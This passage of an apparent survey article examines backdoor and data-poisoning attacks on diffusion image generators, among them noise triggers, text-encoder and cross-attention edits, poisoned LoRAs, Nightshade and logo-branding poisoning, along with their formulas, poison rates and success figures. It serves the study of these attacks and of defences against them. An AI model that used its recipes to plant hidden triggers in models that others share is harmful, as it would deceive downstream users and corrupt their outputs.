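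Very high poison rates can ruin a model, depending on the trigger. At 90 percent, the FID rose as high as 55 with the grey box but stayed below 8 with the stop sign.

VillanDiffusion reduced image quality more on larger images. Chou and colleagues report a successful attack on the CelebA-HQ model at a 20 percent poison rate, but the backdoored model's FID scores were 25 to 85 percent worse than the clean model's. They believe longer training would reduce this gap. Without that improvement, the model would probably fail the quality check in their own threat model.

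### Other samplers, models and tasks

VillanDiffusion's advantage over BadDiffusion with DDIM also held for other fast samplers. With the stop sign as trigger, the hat as target and a 20 percent poison rate, BadDiffusion's MSE with the UniPC sampler was about 0.235, compared with about 0.0001 for VillanDiffusion. VillanDiffusion's FID was also slightly better, at 8.75 against 9.06. BadDiffusion's MSE was still 0.234 at a 50 percent poison rate, so poisoning more of the data did not make up for its wrong correction term.

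Chou and colleagues list seven samplers in nine configurations and add another in the appendix, but many of the results are identical. When the target was a shifted copy of the stop sign, six configurations of UniPC, DPM-Solver, DPM-Solver++ and DEIS had the same FID and MSE at every poison rate, to the last printed digit. PNDM, Heun and LMSD also matched one another exactly. Samplers with different formulas should produce at least slightly different images, so the test software may have run the same sampler under several names. DDIM's results differ from those of both groups, so it is safer to treat the experiments as evidence about three kinds of ODE sampler than about ten.

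The same paper extends the attack to a latent diffusion model of faces, the same kind of model as Stable Diffusion, and to a score-based model. On the latent diffusion model, Chou and colleagues report success with the stop sign and hat at a poison rate of 70 percent. With the eyeglasses and cat, even a rate of 90 percent worsened the FID by at most 7.2 percent. On the score-based model, when the training examples with the trigger alone equalled 70 percent of the original dataset, the trigger worked about 70 percent of the time and the FID worsened by 12.7 percent. Both attacks are possible, but they took far more poison than the 5 percent that BadDiffusion highlights.

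The attacks described so far, from both teams, generate images from pure noise. Chou and colleagues also tried BadDiffusion on inpainting, the repair of damaged pictures, and repeated the test with VillanDiffusion and four fast samplers. They damaged CIFAR-10 images by adding noise, drawing lines through them or cutting out a box. The backdoored models repaired these pictures at least as well as a clean model when the trigger was absent, but generated the target when the picture contained the stop sign trigger. With the hat as the target, the UniPC sampler and a 20 percent poison rate, the MSE was about 0.002 for noise and lines and 0.022 for missing boxes, compared with about 0.3 for a clean model.

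### Who controls the starting noise

In all the experiments without an input picture, triggering the backdoor requires shifting the starting noise by a precise pattern, which the researchers did with a line of their own code. An ordinary user of a text-to-image service types a prompt, and the service's software generates the noise, so an attacker who has planted such a backdoor in the service's model still has no way to trigger it.

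Some services let the user choose a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. This doesn't help the attacker much, because each seed selects one sample of ordinary noise, which by the earlier estimate has about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of activating a modest trigger. A search through four billion seeds would have less than one chance in 100,000 of finding one that worked.

An attacker who runs the model can add the trigger to the starting noise, but has little need for a backdoor. An attacker who wants the picture of the cat already has it, and one who wants varied pictures of a forbidden kind could train an openly harmful generator instead. The backdoor becomes useful when one person supplies the input and the output affects someone else.

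Inpainting is the clearest example of how an attacker could deliver a trigger through an image. If a website repaired old photographs with a backdoored model, the attacker could post a photograph containing the trigger, and anyone who uploaded it for repair would get the target output. The attacker wouldn't need to change the website's code. Image-to-image programs, which redraw a picture the user supplies, could be attacked in a similar way.

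A typical image-to-image program weakens a trigger in the uploaded picture before the denoiser receives it. The program mixes the picture with noise by the ordinary forward formula and starts denoising partway through the process. With Ho and colleagues' settings, the trigger keeps about 28 percent of its strength if the program starts at step 500, and less than 1 percent if it starts at step 1,000. In BadDiffusion's own process, the triggered image has a weight of about 72 percent at step 500 and is mixed with a faint copy of the target, which the uploaded picture lacks. The denoiser would therefore receive an input unlike those used in its training. In a latent model, the trigger must also survive compression by the autoencoder. Whether the inpainting results carry over to a particular program depends on how that program supplies the picture to the model.

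Software that people run on their own computers is more open, because libraries such as *diffusers*, from which Chou and colleagues took their models, let a program supply its own starting noise. An attacker could share a workflow that includes a file of triggered noise, or attack an online service that accepts noise from its customers. Sharing a workflow requires the victim to adopt both the model and the workflow. If the workflow can also run the attacker's code, as TrojDiff's altered sampler would require, the attacker could display the target without any backdoor.

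The condition is easier to meet for watermarking. An owner who obtains a suspected copy of the model can run it locally and add the secret trigger to the starting noise. If the copy is available only through a service that draws its own noise, the owner cannot add the trigger, and neither can an attacker.

The models tested also differ from those in wide use. Chou and colleagues derive a loss for noise triggers in text-to-image models, but they test such triggers only on generators that take no prompt. Truong and Le's 2025 framework still analyses all three early attacks. Other recent work, such as *Tuning Just Enough*, puts the trigger in the prompt, an input that every text-to-image service accepts.

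## Experiments with triggers in the text prompt

An attacker who puts the trigger in the prompt doesn't need access to the starting noise and can get other people to enter the trigger without knowing it. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) suggests that an attacker could offer a tool that improves people's prompts and secretly inserts the trigger. *Tuning Just Enough* adds that people often copy prompts from strangers.

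A prompt passes through several parts of the model before it affects the image, and researchers have planted backdoors in most of them. The part the attacker modifies determines what they have to distribute and how much the attack disturbs the model's normal behaviour.

### Altering the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. The denoiser receives only the numbers that the encoder produces from the prompt. If the altered encoder turns a prompt about boats on a lake into the numbers for a portrait of the singer Rick Astley, the unaltered denoiser generates an image of Rick Astley. Most of their triggers were homoglyphs, which are letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin letters on screen but have different character codes. A homoglyph therefore changes the encoder's input without visibly changing the prompt.

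To plant the backdoor, they start with two identical copies of the encoder. One copy, E, stays fixed, and training changes the other, Ẽ, to reduce

L = −mean cos(E(w), Ẽ(w)) − β · mean cos(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ trigger))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. The first term keeps the encodings of ordinary prompts w unchanged. The second term moves the encoding of any prompt v that contains the trigger to the clean encoder's encoding of the target text y, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The target text can be a fixed description that replaces the whole prompt, or the original prompt with an added attribute such as a style.

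This formula doesn't involve images, so any collection of English text can serve as training data. Planting a backdoor takes less than two minutes, while an earlier attack on CLIP, the model from which Stable Diffusion takes its encoder, required full retraining and hundreds of GPU hours. A model's owner can also use the method protectively, by redirecting words for nudity or violence to something harmless.

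Struppek and colleagues consider a success rate poorly suited to such varied images and also measure how similar the encodings of triggered prompts are to one another. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later computed a success rate in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where they reran the attack as a baseline for their own, SemBD. The trigger worked 98 percent of the time, and the FID hardly changed (24.8, compared with 24.5 for a clean model).

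In a model with several text encoders, an attacker who alters only one might achieve little. *Tuning Just Enough* tests this on Stable Diffusion 3, which combines two CLIP encoders with T5-XXL, a much larger encoder taken from a language model. The study compares every combination of altered encoders to find the smallest one that works about as well as altering all three.

| Target | Smallest sufficient combination | Success rate |
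|---|---|---|
| One object swapped for another | One CLIP encoder | 100% |
| Changed style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% |
| Changed action between two objects | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |
| Whole prompt replaced | All three | 98% |

The extra encoders therefore give little protection against attacks that swap one object for another. They help more against attacks that replace the whole prompt, but altering just the two CLIP encoders, which contain only 15 percent of the parameters, still succeeded 70 percent of the time. Actions were the hardest thing to change, even with all three encoders altered, perhaps because the denoiser also influences how objects interact.

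The study then replaces full retraining with LoRA add-ons for the encoders. The add-ons have at most 0.2 percent as many parameters as the three encoders, and their success rates were within about a percentage point of those of full retraining. The tests for style and whole-prompt targets used only 50 prompts, too few for differences this small to mean much.

### Altering the denoiser

BadT2I, a 2023 attack by Zhai and colleagues, leaves the encoder unchanged and retrains the denoiser on images with triggered captions. An additional loss term keeps the denoiser's behaviour on clean prompts close to the original. When Chen and colleagues retested the attack, the trigger worked 54 percent of the time. *When LoRA Betrays* reports 75 percent, also from a rerun on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

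BadT2I, which changes all 859 million parameters of the denoiser, also takes a lot of memory and time to train. In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured 18.5 gigabytes of GPU memory and 7.5 hours for one pass through 20,000 examples. They found that most of these changes are unnecessary. Their own attack trains 18 million parameters in the part of the denoiser that re-enlarges the image. It needs 5.6 gigabytes and 1.4 hours for the same pass, so it can run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. They report success rates of at least 99.8 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision 4.0.

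The caption attack in the VillanDiffusion paper shows what can go wrong when the encoder stays fixed. Chou and colleagues froze the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained a LoRA for the denoiser with this loss:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, c′)‖²

The first term is ordinary training on a noisy image x_t with its caption's encoding c. The second term uses the target y as the image and c′, the encoding of the caption with the trigger appended. The starting noise is normal in both cases, so no correction term is needed.

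They tried ten triggers on two collections, one of celebrity portraits with descriptions and one of 833 captioned Pokémon pictures. For each trigger they measured the cosine similarity between c and c′. Triggers that changed the encoding a lot worked well: the model produced the target when the caption contained the trigger and normal images when it didn't. With triggers that gave higher similarity, the model also began to produce the target from clean captions, until it did so about as often without the trigger as with it. One trigger worked well on the portraits and badly on the Pokémon pictures, where it changed the encoding less.

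This follows from the loss, because if c and c′ were identical, its two terms would train the denoiser to produce different images from the same input. Since the terms have equal weight, the denoiser would do best by producing the target about half the time for either caption. An attacker who can't alter the encoder therefore needs a trigger that already has a distinctive encoding. The trigger may still be inconspicuous to people, because a letter that looks ordinary on screen can change the encoding considerably.

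### Using a few images or an add-on

Personalisation methods teach a model a new subject, such as a user's dog, from a handful of photographs. Textual inversion learns an encoding for one new word and changes nothing else, whereas DreamBooth retrains the denoiser. *Personalization as a Shortcut* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods to teach the model that a chosen word or phrase refers to the wrong subject. A small number of samples is enough, according to *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The two retests found success rates of 75 and 83 percent, so the attack needs less data but is somewhat less reliable.

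MasqLoRA, the attack in *When LoRA Betrays*, puts the backdoor in an ordinary-looking LoRA, so the victim doesn't have to download an altered model or word list. The LoRA works as described, for example by drawing a particular kind of car, but when the user puts a certain common adjective before the subject, the model draws the attacker's target.

Simply training a LoRA on poisoned data rarely worked, with success rates of 5.4 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9 percent on SDXL. A prompt for a car with an adjective has almost the same encoding as one without the adjective, and a small LoRA has trouble learning two very different pictures for such similar inputs. The model therefore usually produced the normal picture even when the prompt contained the trigger. The leak in VillanDiffusion, where the target also appeared for clean prompts, has a similar cause.

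MasqLoRA gets around this by training the encoder as well, with an extra loss for triggered prompts:

(1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

Here s_p is the similarity between the trigger's encoding and the target's, and s_n is the similarity between the trigger's encoding and the harmless subject's. The first term pulls the trigger towards the target, and the second pushes it away from the harmless subject. The loss could reach zero only if the target and the harmless subject had opposite encodings, so in practice training balances the two terms. The denoiser can already draw the target from an encoding close to the target's own. A second change gives the poisoned examples more weight at the early, noisy steps of generation, which determine the layout of the picture.

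With these changes, the success rate rose to 99.8 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6 percent on SDXL, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the images. The poison rate was 30 percent. Images from clean prompts matched their prompts slightly less well than those from a harmless LoRA. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score, which uses CLIP to compare an image with its prompt, was 31.4, against 32.4 for the harmless LoRA.

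Ordinary users might well type a common adjective, so they could trigger this backdoor without a malicious prompt tool. But they would notice if they asked for a car and got a cat. The aims listed in the paper include advertising and political propaganda, and an unexpected brand logo on a car would be easier to overlook.

### Editing the weights directly

EvilEdit, a 2024 attack by Hao Wang and colleagues, requires no images or training. It changes the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn the encoded prompt c into keys K = W_K c and values V = W_V c. The attacker calculates new matrices that give the trigger the keys and values the target had under the original matrices. The paper's title describes backdooring a model "in one second". The retests found success rates of 98 and 100 percent, higher than for BadT2I or personalisation, which both require training.

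A simplified version shows how such an edit works. Let c be the trigger's encoding, c* the target's, and W either matrix. An edit that sends c to the target's output while changing W as little as possible is

W′ = W + W(c* − c) cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ)

where a larger λ makes the edit more cautious. With λ close to 0, W′c equals Wc*, which is what the attacker wants. The edit also affects every other word. A word with encoding u shifts in the same direction, by a share of about cᵀu/‖c‖². If u is as long as c and has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it, the word gets 10 percent of the shift, and at a similarity of 0.8 it gets 80 percent. An attacker can add terms that protect particular words, but one small matrix can't protect all of them. One edit with a rare trigger may do little harm, while hundreds of edits would interfere with one another.

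### Triggers defined by meaning

In the attacks described so far, the trigger is a particular character, word or phrase, which a defender could in principle find by trying many candidates. SemBD, the attack by Chen and colleagues, is instead triggered by a scene made up of a subject, an action, an object and a place. Any sentence that describes the scene activates the backdoor, whatever its wording.

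Like EvilEdit, SemBD changes the cross-attention matrices, but it uses a short training run to do so. The training moves the K and V of several paraphrases to those of the target prompt. The backdoor generalises to new sentences because paraphrases have similar encodings, and multiplying similar encodings by the same matrix gives similar results. Chen and colleagues tested it on 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5, and all of them triggered it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL, the average success rate over five pairs of scenes and targets was 99.6 percent.

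The difficulty is to stop the backdoor from responding to similar scenes. Without a safeguard, about 80 percent of incomplete descriptions set it off. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained the model to treat fragments of the trigger sentences normally, which reduced the rate to 3 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6 percent on SDXL. Those figures are for prompts built from the same kind of fragments that the training used. Prompts made by modifying the GPT-5 paraphrases gave higher rates:

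| Missing from the scene | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Place | 17.8% | 30.0% |

On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts that left out the subject still activated the backdoor, but unrelated prompts never did. People might also happen to describe a scene made of common elements, so this kind of trigger is harder to keep hidden than an odd character.

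### Several backdoors in one model

People often fine-tune a shared model and upload the result, which others then fine-tune again, so several attackers could plant backdoors in the same model. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) simulates eight attackers who alter Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, planting a total of 50 to 500 backdoors. Each backdoor makes the model replace one concept with another when the prompt contains a trigger word.

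They tested earlier attacks and their own, called Hydra. People judged the images. In the table, clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that produce a matching image. The clean model scored 100 percent.

| Attack | Success, 50 backdoors | Success, 500 backdoors | Clean accuracy, 50 | Clean accuracy, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% |
| Rickrolling | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% |
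| VillanDiffusion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 29.7% |
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |

EvilEdit suffered most, as the calculation above would suggest. With 500 backdoors it had ruined the model, and any user would notice.

Some of these comparisons look unreliable. EvilEdit has identical scores on all three datasets in the study, although the clean model's scores differ between them, so the figures probably come from a single test. VillanDiffusion scored zero at every size, but it scored 91 percent when Chen and colleagues retested it with one backdoor. It was designed to produce a fixed picture rather than swap concepts, so it may never have worked in the study's test.

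Hydra first searches a list of rare words for triggers that already move a concept's encoding towards the target and disturb other concepts as little as possible. It then trains the encoder to keep triggered prompts apart from one another and from clean ones, and finally trains the denoiser. Using random rare words instead, with everything else unchanged, reduced success only to 93 percent but reduced clean accuracy from 98 to 45 percent.

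Wang and colleagues also tested Hydra on newer models, where its success rate was 97 percent on SDXL and 95 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also planted Hydra's backdoors in a model and then applied five other attacks to it. Hydra's success rate fell from 99 to 89 percent, so the later attacks did not remove its backdoors.

The eight attackers in the main test were less independent than real ones would be, because they all used the same method and the researchers gave each of them different concepts. Real attackers might choose the same popular concepts, and their backdoors might then interfere with one another. The experiment shows that one model can hold hundreds of compatible backdoors, which a single attacker could also plant.

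### Damage to prompts without the trigger

Most of these studies check utility with a broad sample of captions. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that this can miss serious damage to prompts related to the backdoor's target. They used Struppek and colleagues' method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to plant a trigger that turns pictures black and white. When they asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat without the trigger, the model drew the cat in colour.

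They measured how far the attack had moved each prompt's encoding f(x):

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

One experiment compared 120 prompts related to the target with 120 neutral ones. For the black-and-white target, the related prompts drifted 9.4 times as far on average as the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 for a blurry style and 1.5 for a dog.

Chen and Zhu explain this with an approximation. If x₀ is the target and δ a small change in wording, the shift in the encoding is

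Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J δ

The first term is small because training barely moves the target. J measures how quickly the shift grows as the wording moves away from the target. The attack makes J large in a few directions, so phrases that mean nearly the same as the target can shift a lot. Styles seem more vulnerable than objects because the affected region is wider.

The drift also affected the images. For some of the black-and-white prompts, the match between image and prompt fell by about a third, and the difference from neutral prompts was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The dog target had no significant effect overall (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that it still reduced the match in the worst cases, but their evidence is thin. Among the worst 5 percent of prompts, the match fell slightly more for those about dogs than for neutral ones, but among the worst 1 percent it fell slightly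 more for the neutral prompts.

Planting a black-and-white backdoor with textual inversion caused little damage of this kind. Textual inversion adds one encoding and doesn't change the encoder's weights, so it is less likely to disturb other prompts. The damage therefore depends on the method as well as the target.

The problem barely shows in an average over general captions because few of them ask for a black-and-white picture. In Struppek and colleagues' original tests, the average match between image and prompt fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28. A photographer who often asks for black-and-white pictures would get much worse results, but would probably assume the model was bad rather than backdoored.

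### Comparing the attacks

The last column of the table gives the newest model in the experiments described above.

| Attack | Part altered | Access needed | Data needed | Kind of target | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | Encoder weights | Any English text | Whole prompt or added attribute | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | Denoiser weights and training | Many captioned images | Patch, object or style | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
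| BadBlocks | Small part of the denoiser | Denoiser weights and training | Captioned images | Fixed image | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| VillanDiffusion (captions) | Denoiser, through a LoRA | Denoiser weights and training | Captioned images, 833 in the smaller test | Fixed image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Personalisation | Encoding of one word, or denoiser | Model weights | A few images | Object | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
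| MasqLoRA | Add-on for encoder and denoiser | Public base model; victim adds only a LoRA | Small set of captioned images | Object or other chosen content | SDXL |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | Model weights, no training | None | Object | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| SemBD | Cross-attention weights | Model weights, short training | Paraphrases of one scene | Scene with several objects | SDXL |
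| Hydra | Encoder and denoiser | Whole model and training | Captioned images for each concept | Swapped object | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |

The need for data and computing power is no longer much of a barrier, since an attacker can choose a method that needs no images, one that needs no training, or one that runs on a gaming graphics card. The exact savings are less certain. Wu and colleagues count VillanDiffusion as altering all 1,066 million parameters of the encoder and denoiser, although Chou and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a LoRA. Wu and colleagues also give 3.2 hours for Rickrolling, compared with the two minutes that Struppek and colleagues report, probably because they timed a full pass through 20,000 examples rather than the time to a working backdoor.

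The success rates need similar caution. Many come from researchers who reran an older attack to show that their own was better, so they had little reason to tune the older one carefully. BadT2I's reported rates of 54 and 75 percent on the same base model show how much such figures can vary. The high scores for EvilEdit and Rickrolling are more convincing because they come from researchers who would have benefited from lower ones.

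Most of the evidence concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Research is moving to newer models slowly. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL for its main detection experiments, with additional tests on two newer transformer models. The older models remain relevant because people still share many LoRAs for them, which is why *When LoRA Betrays* uses them. The results on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 are a better guide to the newest generators, and they suggest that added encoders and a transformer denoiser do not prevent these attacks. None of the experiments attacked a commercial service with secret weights. An outsider would have to attack such a service through its training data, which is a different and harder problem.

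The prompt is a realistic place for a trigger, but the researchers chose the triggers and put them into the test prompts themselves. They did not measure how often people would type a given adjective, paste a stranger's prompt or install an unknown prompt tool. An attacker who types the trigger gains most from a service that filters prompts but does not check images, because a harmless-looking prompt could then produce a forbidden image.

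These experiments didn't deceive anyone either. Chen and colleagues worked on local machines and released no backdoored models, and Wang and colleagues' experiments involved no deployed systems or real users. These were responsible choices, but they mean the experiments don't show how many people would download such a model or LoRA, or how long it would take one of them to notice the backdoor.

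## Experiments in which the attacker controls only training data

Training data may be an outsider's only way to plant a backdoor in a commercial model with secret weights, so it matters how much the weakest attackers, who control only training data, can do.

### What it means for poisoning to work

Chou and colleagues say in the VillanDiffusion paper that traditional data poisoning doesn't work with diffusion models. They require an attack to have both high utility and high specificity, which poisoned data alone can't achieve when the trigger is in the starting noise.

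In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) copied BadNets, the 2017 patch attack on classifiers. Their main experiment used ImageNette, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They stamped a patch on some images from nine of the classes, captioned them as photos of a garbage truck, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the resulting dataset with the usual loss. They count the attack as a success if a prompt for a garbage truck produces the wrong object or a truck with the patch on it, while other prompts still work normally.

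At a poison rate of 10 percent, 54 percent of the "garbage truck" images showed the wrong object with the patch, 19 percent showed a truck with the patch, and 26 percent were normal. For other prompts, the FID was nearly the same as that of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

The wrong objects mostly reflect the mislabeled training images. The poison rate is a share of the nine other classes, so at a rate of 10 percent, about 47 percent of the images captioned as garbage trucks showed something else. At a rate of 5 percent, about 31 percent did, and 34 percent of the generated images showed the wrong object. The patched trucks are more surprising, because none of the real trucks in the training data had a patch. The model had apparently learned to associate the patch with the caption separately from the object. At a poison rate of 1 percent, patched trucks were the main effect.

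Altering the loss adds little to this kind of attack. In a similar test with cats and dogs at a 50 percent poison rate, BadT2I, which alters the loss, produced the wrong animal with a patch 58 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for poisoned data alone.

Pan and colleagues' results contradict Chou and colleagues' literal claim, but not the reasoning behind it, which concerns triggers in the noise. Lin and colleagues classify the attack as a backdoor, though it is closer to ordinary poisoning because the patch appears in the output and anyone who asks for a garbage truck can see the damage.

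### A hidden trigger planted through data

A later experiment on ControlNet is a better counterexample. ControlNet is an add-on that lets the user guide a diffusion model with a second image, such as an outline drawing. Its training data consist of outlines paired with finished pictures, so an attacker can tamper with the input as well as the output.

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) stamped a logo on some photographs, extracted the outlines again so that they included the logo, and paired these outlines with one fixed explicit image. They then trained each ControlNet on 1,000 images, using the standard loss. The table shows how often an outline with the logo produced the explicit image.

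| Training images | Base model | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet (objects) | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Ten poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor with a hidden trigger and a fixed target. The exact success rates are less reliable. With Stable Diffusion 2 on faces, success fell from 98 to 74 percent when the poison rate rose from 1 to 5 percent, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

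The attack would be harder outside the laboratory. The logo covers a tenth of the image, and the backdoor hardly ever activated when the user set the ControlNet's strength below 0.4. A developer who screened the training data for explicit images would also find the poisoned examples, although an attacker could choose a less conspicuous target.

### Corrupting one concept

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that an attacker who targets one word has to counter only the clean images for that word and related words, not the whole collection. Poisoning even 1 percent of a collection of a billion images would take ten million images. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, they found that "dog" appeared in about 0.1 percent of the captions and that over 92 percent of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04 percent.

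The first experiment used simple mislabelling, such as pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. The model was trained from scratch on a million captioned images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each targeted concept. Human judges found that the model drew the wrong thing 82 percent of the time with 500 poisoned images and 98 percent of the time with 1,000.

Mislabelled images are easy to filter out, so Nightshade disguises them. It starts with a real photograph x of a dog and a correct caption. It then generates a typical picture of a cat, x_a, and searches for a small change δ to the photograph that minimises

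‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(d(δ) − p, 0)

F is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into the numbers the denoiser works with. The first term brings the numbers for the altered dog picture closer to those for the cat picture. The second term penalises the change, δ, if its visibility, d(δ), exceeds a limit p, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A person still sees a dog, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

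Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on a model trained from scratch and on three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, each of which they updated with 100,000 new images. About 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt a concept in each of the four models. When they used 200, an automatic classifier judged more than 84 percent of the generated images wrong, compared with less than 8 percent for clean models.

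For the three existing models, the figure of 100 images applies to the update, not to the original training. If "dog" is as common in the update as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 of the 100,000 captions mention it, so there are roughly as many poisoned images as clean images of dogs. For the model trained from scratch, the amount of poison needed was about 2 percent of the clean data related to the concept, and it grew in proportion to that data. The existing models had originally learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images. If the 2 percent rule held at that scale, corrupting one concept during the original training would take about 20,000 images, which is 200 times the 100 used in the update but still far fewer than ten million.

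Poisoning one concept also damages related ones. With 200 poisoned images aimed at one concept in SDXL, Nightshade succeeded 96 percent of the time for that concept, 94 percent for its closest neighbours and 5 percent for distant ones. Chen and Zhu trained a model on 100 mislabelled pet photographs that were not disguised as Nightshade's are, and also found that the encodings of related prompts had shifted.

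Poisoning many concepts can badly degrade a model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL, its FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. At 100 images per concept, this took 25,000 poisoned images, or a fifth of the training data if they were added to the 100,000 clean images.

Nightshade has no secret trigger, since anyone who types "dog" sets it off. The damage is meant to be visible, because Shan and colleagues offer the tool to artists to deter companies from using their work without permission. A developer who notices the damage can revert to an older version of the model, but further training on clean data may not undo it. When Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it on another 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84 percent of the time.

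Nightshade's disguise worked against the filters of the time. A filter that checks whether captions match their images found 89 percent of the simply mislabelled pairs but only 47 percent of Nightshade's, and it wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean data. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a later method by Foerster and colleagues that trains a network to reconstruct the pattern that tools like Nightshade add to an image and then subtracts it. A developer who expects Nightshade can therefore remove much of it, at least until somebody designs a less regular pattern.

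### Copyrighted pictures and logos

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who owns the copyright to a picture and wants somebody else's model to reproduce it so that the attacker can sue. The picture itself never appears in the training data.

The attack plants a backdoor using only images and captions. It splits the picture into about five elements, such as a hat or a pair of wings, and places each one in several new images whose captions include a phrase for that element. After training, the model puts the elements back together when a prompt combines all the phrases. The trigger is an ordinary description that other users are unlikely to type in full.

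Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as infringing if a copy-detection program gave it a similarity score above 0.5. At a poison rate of 10 percent, 33 percent of the triggered images passed this threshold when the target was a Pokémon picture, and 48 percent passed when the target came from the image generator Midjourney. The Pokémon result is less convincing because the most similar clean picture in that collection already scored 0.49 on average. A score just above 0.5 might therefore mean only that the model had generated a similar Pokémon.

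Further tests with the Midjourney pictures varied the numbers of poisoned and clean images separately. The table combines them in order of poison rate.

| Poisoned images | Clean images | Poison rate | Infringing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
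| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.0% |

Success depended much more on the poisoning rate than on the number of poisoned images. The paper's abstract highlights a poisoning rate of 0.20 percent, but at that rate only about one in a hundred images generated with the trigger was infringing. That might be enough for a lawsuit, since the attacker can keep generating images until one infringes, but it would be a poor result for most other purposes.

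The paper's claim that stronger diffusion models are easier to backdoor rests on five versions of Stable Diffusion. At a 10 percent poisoning rate, the attack's success rate on the Midjourney images rose from 18 percent on version 1.1 to 48 percent on version 1.4, then fell to 45 percent on version 1.5. Better models may well be better at combining the elements, but these versions share one design and differ mainly in how long they were trained.

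In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model add a logo to its images without being asked. Their program finds a natural place for the logo in each training image, such as a backpack or a mug, and blends it in, leaving the captions unchanged. When they fine-tuned SDXL on these images, it began to put the logo into pictures for unrelated prompts. They also tried tying the logo to a common phrase about image quality or to the word "backpack". The table shows how many generated images contained the logo, with dashes for combinations they did not report.

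| Poison rate | No trigger | Phrase about quality | "Backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

Without a trigger, the attacker must poison a large share of the data, which is practical for someone who publishes a whole dataset for others to use but hardly for someone who can only add a few images to a large collection. A trigger greatly reduces the amount of poisoned data needed because, as Shan and colleagues explain, the poison has to outweigh only the clean images that share the trigger.

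The attack also worked on FLUX, a newer transformer model. When all the training images contained the logo, 24 percent of the generated images did too. Human reviewers and GPT-4o rarely detected the logos in single training images, but GPT-4o could detect them when it received several images at once, because the same logo recurred. Jang and colleagues also found that a second model fine-tuned on the first one's output reproduced the logo, so the attack can spread through shared images.

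### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all of these experiments involve fine-tuning on a fairly small collection. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) also describes poisoning of text-to-image models as mostly limited to fine-tuning. Of the experiments above that trained a generator from scratch, Shan and colleagues' used the largest collection, a million captioned images. The original training of a large model uses hundreds of millions or billions.

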